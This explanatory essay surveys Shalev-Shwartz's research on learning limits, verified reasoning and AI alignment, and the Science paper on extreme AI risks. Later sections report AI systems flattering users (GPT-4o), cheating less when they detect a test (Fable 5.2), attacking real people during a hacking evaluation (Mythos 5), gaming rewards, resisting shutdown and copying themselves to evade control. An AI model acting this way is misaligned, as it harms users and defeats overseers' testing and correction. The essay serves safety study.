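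Their evidence about rivals is weaker. They cited public data showing that version 12.3.6 of Tesla's software drove about 300 miles, or roughly 10 hours, between critical interventions, while carmakers working with Mobileye wanted 10 million hours. The comparison comes from a competitor and covers software from early 2024, so it is a poor guide to what Tesla's cars can do in late 2026. They also cited Waymo as proof that an engineered system can have a small enough bias to drive safely. Waymo's success shows that compound systems can work, but not that an end-to-end system couldn't do as well.

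### Why learning slows in the tail

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) explain why adding data may help less than expected. They imagine a network that sees one common situation in 90 per cent of its training examples. Two actions are equally good there, such as merging left or right, but each recording shows only the one the driver chose. Even after the network has learned that both are equally likely, every new recording pushes its weights towards the action it shows. These pushes cancel out on average, but they still make the weights drift randomly.

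A rare situation, with probability p and a single correct answer, pushes the weights in the same direction every time. After T training steps, this useful signal has a size of about pT. In a problem with d dimensions, the drift along any one direction is about √(T/d). The signal stands out only if p√(Td) is at least about 1, which requires

T ≥ 1/(d·p²).

A situation that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the frequency of the i-th most common rare situation is proportional to i^(−β), where a smaller β means a heavier tail. The number of steps needed to reach an error of ε then grows as ε^(−2β/(β−1)). Halving the error takes 16 times as much data when β = 2 and 1,024 times as much when β = 1.25, compared with about twice as much in classical learning theory.

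Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call these limits information-theoretic, but their construction does not support that description. Each rare situation has one fixed answer, so a learner that memorised it would need to see it only once. Learning is slow because gradient descent uses small batches of data in their natural proportions, which developers can change. According to the formula, making a rare situation ten times more common in the training data cuts the number of steps a hundredfold. A fleet can collect the data needed for this by recording the moments around each intervention. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that end-to-end learning can still work and say they are criticising the naive strategy of collecting more data. They refer readers to Mobileye's Meteor agent for the company's own way around the problem.

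### Checking every step of an argument

Shalev-Shwartz's work on language models is part of doubleAI, formerly AAI, where his documented role is that of a founder and theorist. *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory, and its contribution note lists him under conceptualization, formal analysis and writing.

The team considers general AI the wrong goal, because humanity's greatest achievements often come from people with deep expertise in a narrow field. Following the AI researcher François Chollet, they define intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and they require the system to keep learning while it is in use. They think reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 search for an answer while in use but do not learn.

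Such models lack precision most of all. If each step of an argument is wrong with probability ε, then k steps are all correct with probability (1−ε)^k, or about e^(−kε). With an error rate of 1 per cent, an argument of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. For it to succeed 95 per cent of the time, the error rate would have to be at most about one in 2,000 steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the system to reduce ε as it works, by testing each step on examples.

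Suppose the system has to write a program for some task. Four components take part:

- The actor proposes several possible next steps, each a small function that works on earlier results.
- The example validator, which the actor supplies with each proposal, tells whether that function's output on a given input is correct.
- The critic runs every proposal on m random inputs and keeps only those that pass every test.
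- The decomposition oracle judges the overall plan. It does not check the individual steps, only whether they would solve the task if each did what it should.

Theorem 1 gives the number of test inputs. Let the program have at most kmax steps, let the actor offer |P| proposals for each, and let the oracle be wrong with probability at most ε/2. If

m ≥ (2kmax/ε)·ln(|P|·kmax/δ),

then with probability at least 1−δ the finished program gives a wrong answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The proof applies the sampling bound to each step. Half of the permitted error goes to the oracle, and the steps share the other half equally.

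For 100 steps, 100 proposals per step and ε = δ = 0.05, the critic needs about 48,800 inputs. Each step then errs on at most one input in 4,000, and the whole program errs on at most 5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the unchecked argument. But the bound assumes that the proposals do not depend on the test inputs. If the actor's choice of later steps depends on which earlier ones passed, the critic may need fresh inputs for each step.

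The team calls this kind of reasoning "System 3", extending the psychologists' distinction between System 1, quick intuition, and System 2, deliberate thought. It is modelled on the scientific method. If the search finds no program that passes, the system answers "I don't know". That answer is valuable for safety, but it is only as trustworthy as the validators and the oracle. For algorithms, a slow brute-force program can often check the answers of a fast one, and in science an experiment may provide the check. The team admits that these components are harder to build for poorly understood fields. The oracle is an especially strong assumption, since recognising a correct plan for a new problem may be nearly as hard as finding one.

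A second version of the method needs no oracle. The system writes the main function first, using slow but correct stand-ins for the helper functions it hasn't written yet. It can then test the main function directly, record the inputs that reach each helper, and later use those inputs to test the helper's fast version. This works well for sorting a list, where a slow but correct program is easy to write.

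### The Diligent Learner

Checking steps is of little use if the system cannot find good ones. In *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025) take the validator as given and ask how a model could learn to search. Textbooks mostly print finished solutions, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call golden paths, and leave out the dead ends. To prove that no positive whole numbers a, b and c without a common factor satisfy a² + b² = 6c², a mathematician might compare the remainders after division by 2, get nowhere, go back and succeed with 3, but the textbook shows only the attempt with 3.

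Their method, the Diligent Learner, trains a model to add a step, announce a solution, or backtrack to an earlier step that it names. The search is depth-first, which means that the model follows one line of thought until it succeeds or fails before trying another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the method learns efficiently under two conditions:

1. From any partial solution that can still succeed, the model can learn to propose a good next step with probability at least γ. This probability must not shrink towards zero as the argument gets longer.
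2. Given a failed argument that is long enough, the model can learn to find the last point from which it could still have succeeded.

Lemma 1 assumes that every correct solution has fewer than Tmax steps. For a chosen small error allowance δ, a trained model gets B = ln(Tmax/δ)/γ attempts at each step, rounded up. If its proposals and its backtracking each fall short of the required standard with probability at most γδ/(2Tmax), it finds a correct solution with probability at least 1−4δ and backtracks at most (B−1)(Tmax−1) times.

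If γ = 0.2, Tmax = 20 and δ = 0.05, then ln(400)/0.2 = 29.96, so the model gets 30 attempts per step. It backtracks at most 29 × 19 = 551 times and succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time. Without backtracking, the chance of 19 good steps in a row would be 0.2^19, or one in 19 trillion. The guarantee requires that backtracking go wrong at most once in 4,000 times. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that this limit can be relaxed for a model that doesn't go back far enough, since that only adds time. Going back too far destroys progress and has to stay rare.

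Training begins at the end of each golden path, where the model only has to find the last step, and moves gradually towards the beginning. At each stage the model tries several next steps and uses what it has already learned to complete the path from each one. A limit on the number of branches keeps the amount of computation from growing exponentially. The failed branches become examples of when to backtrack.

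### Why other methods can fail

To show that this effort is necessary, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct problems on which the usual methods fail. One starts with a parity of n hidden bits, the kind of function that gradient descent fails to learn. Every later step is easy because it depends only on the previous step and one bit of the input.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate golden paths, in which the preceding step is always correct. The model learns the easy steps perfectly, but in use it has to guess the first one, and half the time it carries a wrong guess through to the end. It could avoid this by computing the final answer directly, as the parity of just four input bits. But the rule that relies on the preceding step is simpler and fits the training data perfectly, so the model learns that one, which is an example of shortcut learning. If a problem contains 20 independent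 copies of the puzzle, the model gets them all right about once in a million attempts.

Reinforcement learning fails on such problems when success is too rare. If all 100 of a model's attempts fail, the training signal doesn't show which were better. Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a step by playing out possible continuations, has the same problem. Tree of Thoughts, which explores many partial solutions, can take exponential time. Its breadth-first version has to keep track of too many possibilities, and its depth-first version backs up only one step at a time, even when the whole approach cannot work.

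The obstacle in these examples is computation, more than a shortage of data. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that when a learner sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs grows at most in proportion to the length of the argument. When the learner sees every step, the number does not depend on the length.

### Tests of the theory

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that the Diligent Learner may be a step towards superintelligence, because a machine could search deeper and wider trees of ideas than any person. They had not yet tested its assumptions on real reasoning problems. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) built a working training system for small language models based on the theory. In their main test, a model had to find its way through a graph while seeing only the exits from its current position. It solved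 3.8 per cent of the graphs after training on golden paths alone, and 76.5 per cent after training on failed branches as well. The success rate rose from 65 to 82 per cent on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, the results table shows a rise from 29 to 50 per cent, but the abstract gives a gain of only 13 points.

These results support the claim that models need to learn from failure, but only for small puzzles with exact validators. In their theory, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommended showing the model only its current line of thought, but Beresnev and colleagues got better Sudoku results by leaving a short note about the failed branch.

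The criticism of reinforcement learning has held up less well. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) studies a maze with W branches, each with K sections in a row and L parallel paths through every section. A model trained on golden paths learns only to go forward, so its search time grows as W·L^K. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for long routes, teaches the model to leave wrong branches efficiently, so the time grows only as W·K. The maze is easier in one crucial way, because each attempt continues until it reaches the target, so it always produces something to learn from. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce backtracking by itself when early attempts succeed often enough. Wei and Kim also show that supervised fine-tuning works if the examples include the backtracking of a model trained with reinforcement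 learning.

The condition that γ stays above zero looks doubtful for language models working without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that their chance of choosing the right next step collapses as problems get deeper, even when they can combine the individual relationships. Letting them track their progress in executable code reduces the collapse. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) finds that six strong models also lose accuracy on deeper logic problems, although it measures final answers rather than single steps. A much smaller model trained on these problems by reinforcement learning still solved 40 per cent of them at a depth of 28, and only one of the six matched that score.

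Errors may build up faster than e^(−kε) predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate per step as rising as the argument gets longer. For GPT-4o, an older model, the chance of an error-free argument falls to 50 per cent after about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2 per cent, it would fall to 50 per cent after about 35.

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software confirmed several of the solutions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wrote in 2025 that even the most advanced models often fail completely once a task is hard enough. That claim now understates what the best systems can do. Their impossibility results still stand, because they concern specially constructed problems. The successes also fit their distinction between finding a solution and validating it, since a proof checker is a validator that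 can reliably reject a false step.

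## His definition of AI alignment, and the Science paper on extreme risks

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) address AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to do what its designers want when they can state their wishes only imperfectly. A program can reject a false step in a mathematical proof, but no program can check whether an AI system's effects on the world are acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors therefore leave that judgment to people and work out when human approval amounts to a guarantee.

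The usual illustration is a robot that must fill a cauldron. It gets a reward of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, so it may flood the building to make sure. A stop button does not help, because the robot would lose its reward if someone pressed it and so has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the designers reward the robot when the button is pressed, it will press the button itself or, if they prevent that, manipulate a person into pressing it. Shalev-Shwartz used this example in a keynote on 20 March 2023, according to Tel Aviv University's *The 2nd Annual Conference of The Center for AI and Data Science*. In his slides, *4 AI revolutions in AI happened in the last 4 years*, he concluded that the problem was "unsolvable for AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a system with the broad abilities of a person.

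In 2020 he and his colleagues thought AGI was far off, but they argued that the danger did not depend on it. Without any new science, a company could train a fairly good product on data, release it, and then let it keep learning from its own actions in the real world. The product's reward could be a trade secret.

### Empty cars and happy users

Their first example is a fleet of millions of self-driving cars that learn in this way. The reward function penalises accidents, driving below the speed limit, and abrupt changes in acceleration. One day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, and the empty cars lock their doors and drive along the motorway at exactly the speed limit. They have no accidents and no passengers who want to stop, so their reward is close to its maximum. The designers forgot to include a reward for carrying people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't consider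 this a catastrophe, but they argue that a strong enough optimiser will find a gap like this no matter how many terms the designers add.

The second example would be harder to notice. A chat-bot with hundreds of millions of users gets a reward for making people happy. It learns that people tend to be happier when they are less intelligent, and steers its users towards a life of carelessness and fun. A generation might pass before anyone noticed the decline in intelligence, if anyone ever did.

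In both cases, the learner changes the world during training to raise its reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this strategic misalignment. They contrast it with agnostic misalignment, in which the learner only measures the world during training and the harm comes later as a side effect. Netflix, for example, trained a system to predict what people would like to watch, and binge-watching emerged after the launch. Self-driving cars might work as intended and still cause unrest by putting professional drivers out of work. Combustion engines and cattle farming have contributed to climate change without any AI. They argue that a definition of misalignment that includes such cases would classify every technology as unsafe and is therefore useless.

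### From a verifier to a simulator

They begin with a definition meant to capture the existing literature, in three steps:

1. An alignment verifier is a function that takes a sequence of states of the world and returns 1 if the sequence is acceptable to people and 0 if it is not.
2. A probability distribution over sequences is δ-aligned if a sequence drawn from it is acceptable with probability at least 1−δ.
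3. A reward is (ε, δ)-aligned if every policy that comes within ε of the highest possible average reward produces a δ-aligned distribution.

They read earlier work as requiring this with ε and δ both zero. In theory, designers could align almost any reward by adding a huge penalty for every sequence the verifier rejects. But nobody knows how to write the verifier as an efficient program, and a huge penalty for a rare event would bring back the variance problem that the same three researchers found in 2016 when they tried to penalise accidents.

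This definition still counts the unemployed drivers as a failure of alignment. To exclude such cases, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduce a buffered environment, a simulator with the same observations and actions as the real world but its own, usually simpler, set of states. A learner is δ-non-strategic if it trains in such a simulator and its final policy is δ-aligned there. They classify any harm the policy later does in the real world as a side effect or misuse, since the learner was optimising only what happened in the simulator.

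The formal definition does not quite match the idea behind it, because it does not test whether the learner changed anything on purpose. A simulated driver that crashes too often through clumsiness fails the definition, just as a scheming one would. A chatbot that learned to flatter simulated users could pass if the flattery did no visible harm in the simulator, and any damage to real users' judgement would then count as a side effect.

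### Theorem 1: learning from data

Theorem 1 is that learning from data is non-strategic. Learning from data means fitting a rule to a fixed collection of examples, as when a network learns to label photographs or fill in missing words. The proof treats the training set as the simulator. Each state is an example together with its correct answer, and the rule's answer is its action. The examples are drawn at random regardless of the rule's answers, so every rule produces the same distribution of states. The verifier checks only the states, so if the examples were acceptable at the start, they remain acceptable whichever rule the learner picks.

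The theorem therefore places no restriction on the answers. A rule that labels every tumour harmless is as "aligned" as an accurate one, since neither changes the scans. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the verifier can ignore actions without loss of generality, which is usually right because a state can include a record of earlier actions. But in this proof, such a record would make the states depend on the rule, and the argument would fail.

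The gap matters more for a language model than for a program that sorts photographs. People read a language model's output and act on it, and each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. Theorem 1 covers the model's training on stored text, but not its conversations.

Developers also rarely rely only on learning from data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model, fine-tunes it on good responses, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The theorem does not apply to the reinforcement learning stage.

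### Theorem 2: certifying a policy

For reinforcement learning in a simulator, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person who watches a simulated sequence of events can tell whether it is acceptable (the human validator assumption). In Theorem 2, they then apply the sampling bound used for test driving. If people watch at least ln(1/ν)/δ random sequences produced by a policy and find all of them acceptable, the policy is δ-aligned in the simulator with confidence 1−ν.

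For δ = 0.001 and ν = 0.05, that is about 3,000 sequences, which one person could watch in 50 hours at a minute each. But the certificate allows one bad sequence in a thousand. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, that rate would allow half a million bad conversations a week. Certifying a rate of one in a billion would take 3 billion sequences, or about 5,700 years of viewing. As with test driving, each new version of the policy needs a new sample.

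The number also depends on how well people judge. If they overlook half of the bad sequences at random, they need to watch twice as many, and no number is enough if they cannot recognise a certain kind of harm at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "the matrix problem", after the film in which people do not know that their world is an illusion. With their chat-bot, for example, a person watching the simulation would not see intelligence decline if the simulator did not display it. They leave open when the assumption holds, but expect it to hold only in narrow applications.

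They say training a reinforcement learner in the real world is "not safe", because even producing the sequences that people would check could do harm. They want a digital counterpart of the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets ethical principles for medical research on people.

### A chat-bot that pleased its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause this by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers.

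Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

This closely resembles the chat-bot rewarded for making people happy, and it shows a weakness in the human validator assumption. Flattery pleases the person judging it, so users who enjoyed the new version were poor judges of whether it was good for them. The expert testers did better, which suggests that the choice of validators matters as much as their number. The problem also became apparent within days, but a gradual change might have lasted much longer.

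The strategic–agnostic distinction fits the episode less well. OpenAI says the ratings were ChatGPT data that it used in training, and does not describe a model that manipulated users while it learned. On that account, the flattery was agnostic, an unintended consequence of optimising a flawed measure. Yet it had little in common with methane from cows, and it is plainly the kind of failure that alignment research exists to prevent.

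### Models that behave differently under test

Even perfect validators can judge only the behaviour they see. Theorem 2 certifies a policy in the simulator, so the certificate is useful only if the policy behaves the same way after release. In 2020 that depended mainly on how realistic the simulator was. It now also depends on whether a model detects that it is being tested.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Testing only with that line would therefore have underestimated the cheating rate without it by a factor of nearly five. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered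 the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and the direction of the change depended on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The guarantee still holds if a test makes a model look worse than it is, but not if the test makes it look better. Engineers cannot tell from the test results alone which kind of test they have.

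The simulator may not contain the harm, either. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a belief that nothing is real does not fully explain its behaviour.

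Engineers could avoid the mismatch by sampling from real use, but then any harm would already have affected real people. They could also monitor the system continuously after release, although AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### The Science paper

By 2023 the risk of human extinction from AI had become a public issue. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes an open letter in March that called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and a one-sentence statement two months later that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Shalev-Shwartz signed a much broader warning than his earlier ones, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which set out what companies and governments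 should do. The 24 signatories also included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

Shalev-Shwartz appears to have made no public comment on the paper. His signature is therefore the only evidence that he agrees with it, and it does not show which proposals he cares about most. The paper's disclosure of interests lists his post at Mobileye. He also had a stake in advanced AI through doubleAI, which by Globes's dating was two months old when the paper's first version appeared. Schweiger (2026), in *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA’s GPU Code*, names him as the company's chief technology officer.

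Bengio and colleagues group the risks into large-scale social harms, malicious use, and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. A system with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers to avoid being shut down. It might not need to do any of this, because companies and armies that fear losing to competitors could voluntarily hand over important decisions. In the worst case, this could lead to human extinction.

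Two of these three groups are harms that the 2020 paper had called "not of interest", because they are not specific to AI. The 2020 definitions also count a model trained only on stored data as "safe", however capable it is, whereas Bengio and colleagues want the closest scrutiny for the most capable models, regardless of how developers train them. The positions are compatible if "safe" means only that the learner is not strategic, but a regulator who relied on the 2020 definitions would exempt some of the systems that most worry Bengio and colleagues.

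### What it asks for

The most specific demand in the paper is that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The research would cover problems such as supervising systems that can produce false but convincing output, understanding their inner workings, and detecting dangerous abilities before release.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" recommends that governments protect whistleblowers, test models for abilities such as hacking or copying themselves, and require developers to register their most powerful systems and report incidents. It also recommends holding developers liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy and halt work on them. Until such rules exist, companies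 should publish "if-then" commitments that specify what they will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

The October 2023 version already mentioned pausing development, but it did not place the burden of proof on developers. The *Science* version does, and it asks them for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Safety cases are already used for air traffic control and medical devices. Mobileye's argument for its cars has a similar form, with stated assumptions, a proof for driving decisions and error rates for the sensors. Nobody has an equivalent for advanced autonomous AI, and Bengio and colleagues say that people would not know how to make such systems safe or test them properly. If applied literally, the burden of proof would therefore stop the most advanced systems until the research succeeds.

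Existing rules cover some of what the paper recommends. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, passed the same year, makes large developers publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers. Neither law requires a licence to develop a model or sets a minimum budget for safety research, and both let a developer release a model without first convincing a regulator that it is safe. AISI tests models before release, as the paper recommends, but it is not a regulator. The if-then commitments have come mostly from companies. At a summit in Seoul, the day after *Science* published the paper, 16 companies promised to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits.

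Those promises have not removed the pressure to move fast. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that, in September 2026, OpenAI did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

One serious objection is that strict regulation helps the companies it is meant to restrain. *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Merion West's interview with David Krueger, one of the paper's signatories, raises the concern that innovation tends to stagnate and the firms with the best political connections concentrate power among themselves. The paper's answer is to limit the heaviest duties to the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers and to spare academic research and small, predictable models. This protects small firms as long as they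 stay small, but a challenger at the frontier would need a licence and a safety case, though a firm that can pay for the supercomputer can probably pay for those too. The concern about political connections is harder to answer, because officials who can refuse licences can also use that power to favour their friends.

### How soon

In 2020, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that AGI was "not around the corner any time soon". They expected learning from data to reach a ceiling because of limits on computation and sample size, and cited his own theoretical work on those limits. They expected learning from experience to reach a ceiling too, because it needed a simulator, and human conversation is far harder to simulate than a game. Three and a half years later, he signed a paper that took seriously the possibility of AI outperforming people in many critical domains by the end of the 2030s.

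The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but the urgency is new. His March 2023 keynote may explain why. He listed reasoning among the recent revolutions in AI and remarked that language models had acquired it although nobody had trained them to reason. He still made the same alignment argument as in 2020, so he seems to have changed his mind about what AI could do rather than about how to define the danger.

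The mathematical results of 2026 show that the later view has held up better, but the 2020 paper was more accurate about the method. It warned about combining learning from data with learning from experience, which developers now routinely do.

Some experts doubt the more extreme forecasts. Yoav Shoham, who founded AI21 Labs, where Shalev-Shwartz has also worked, says in CTech's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations* that such forecasts don't account for how limited the technology is. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that would let governments act without first settling this disagreement. The requirements would tighten automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability, and relax if progress slowed. Such rules need tests that reliably show when a model has reached each level. A model that performs differently when it recognises a test could pass a threshold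 without triggering the stricter requirements.
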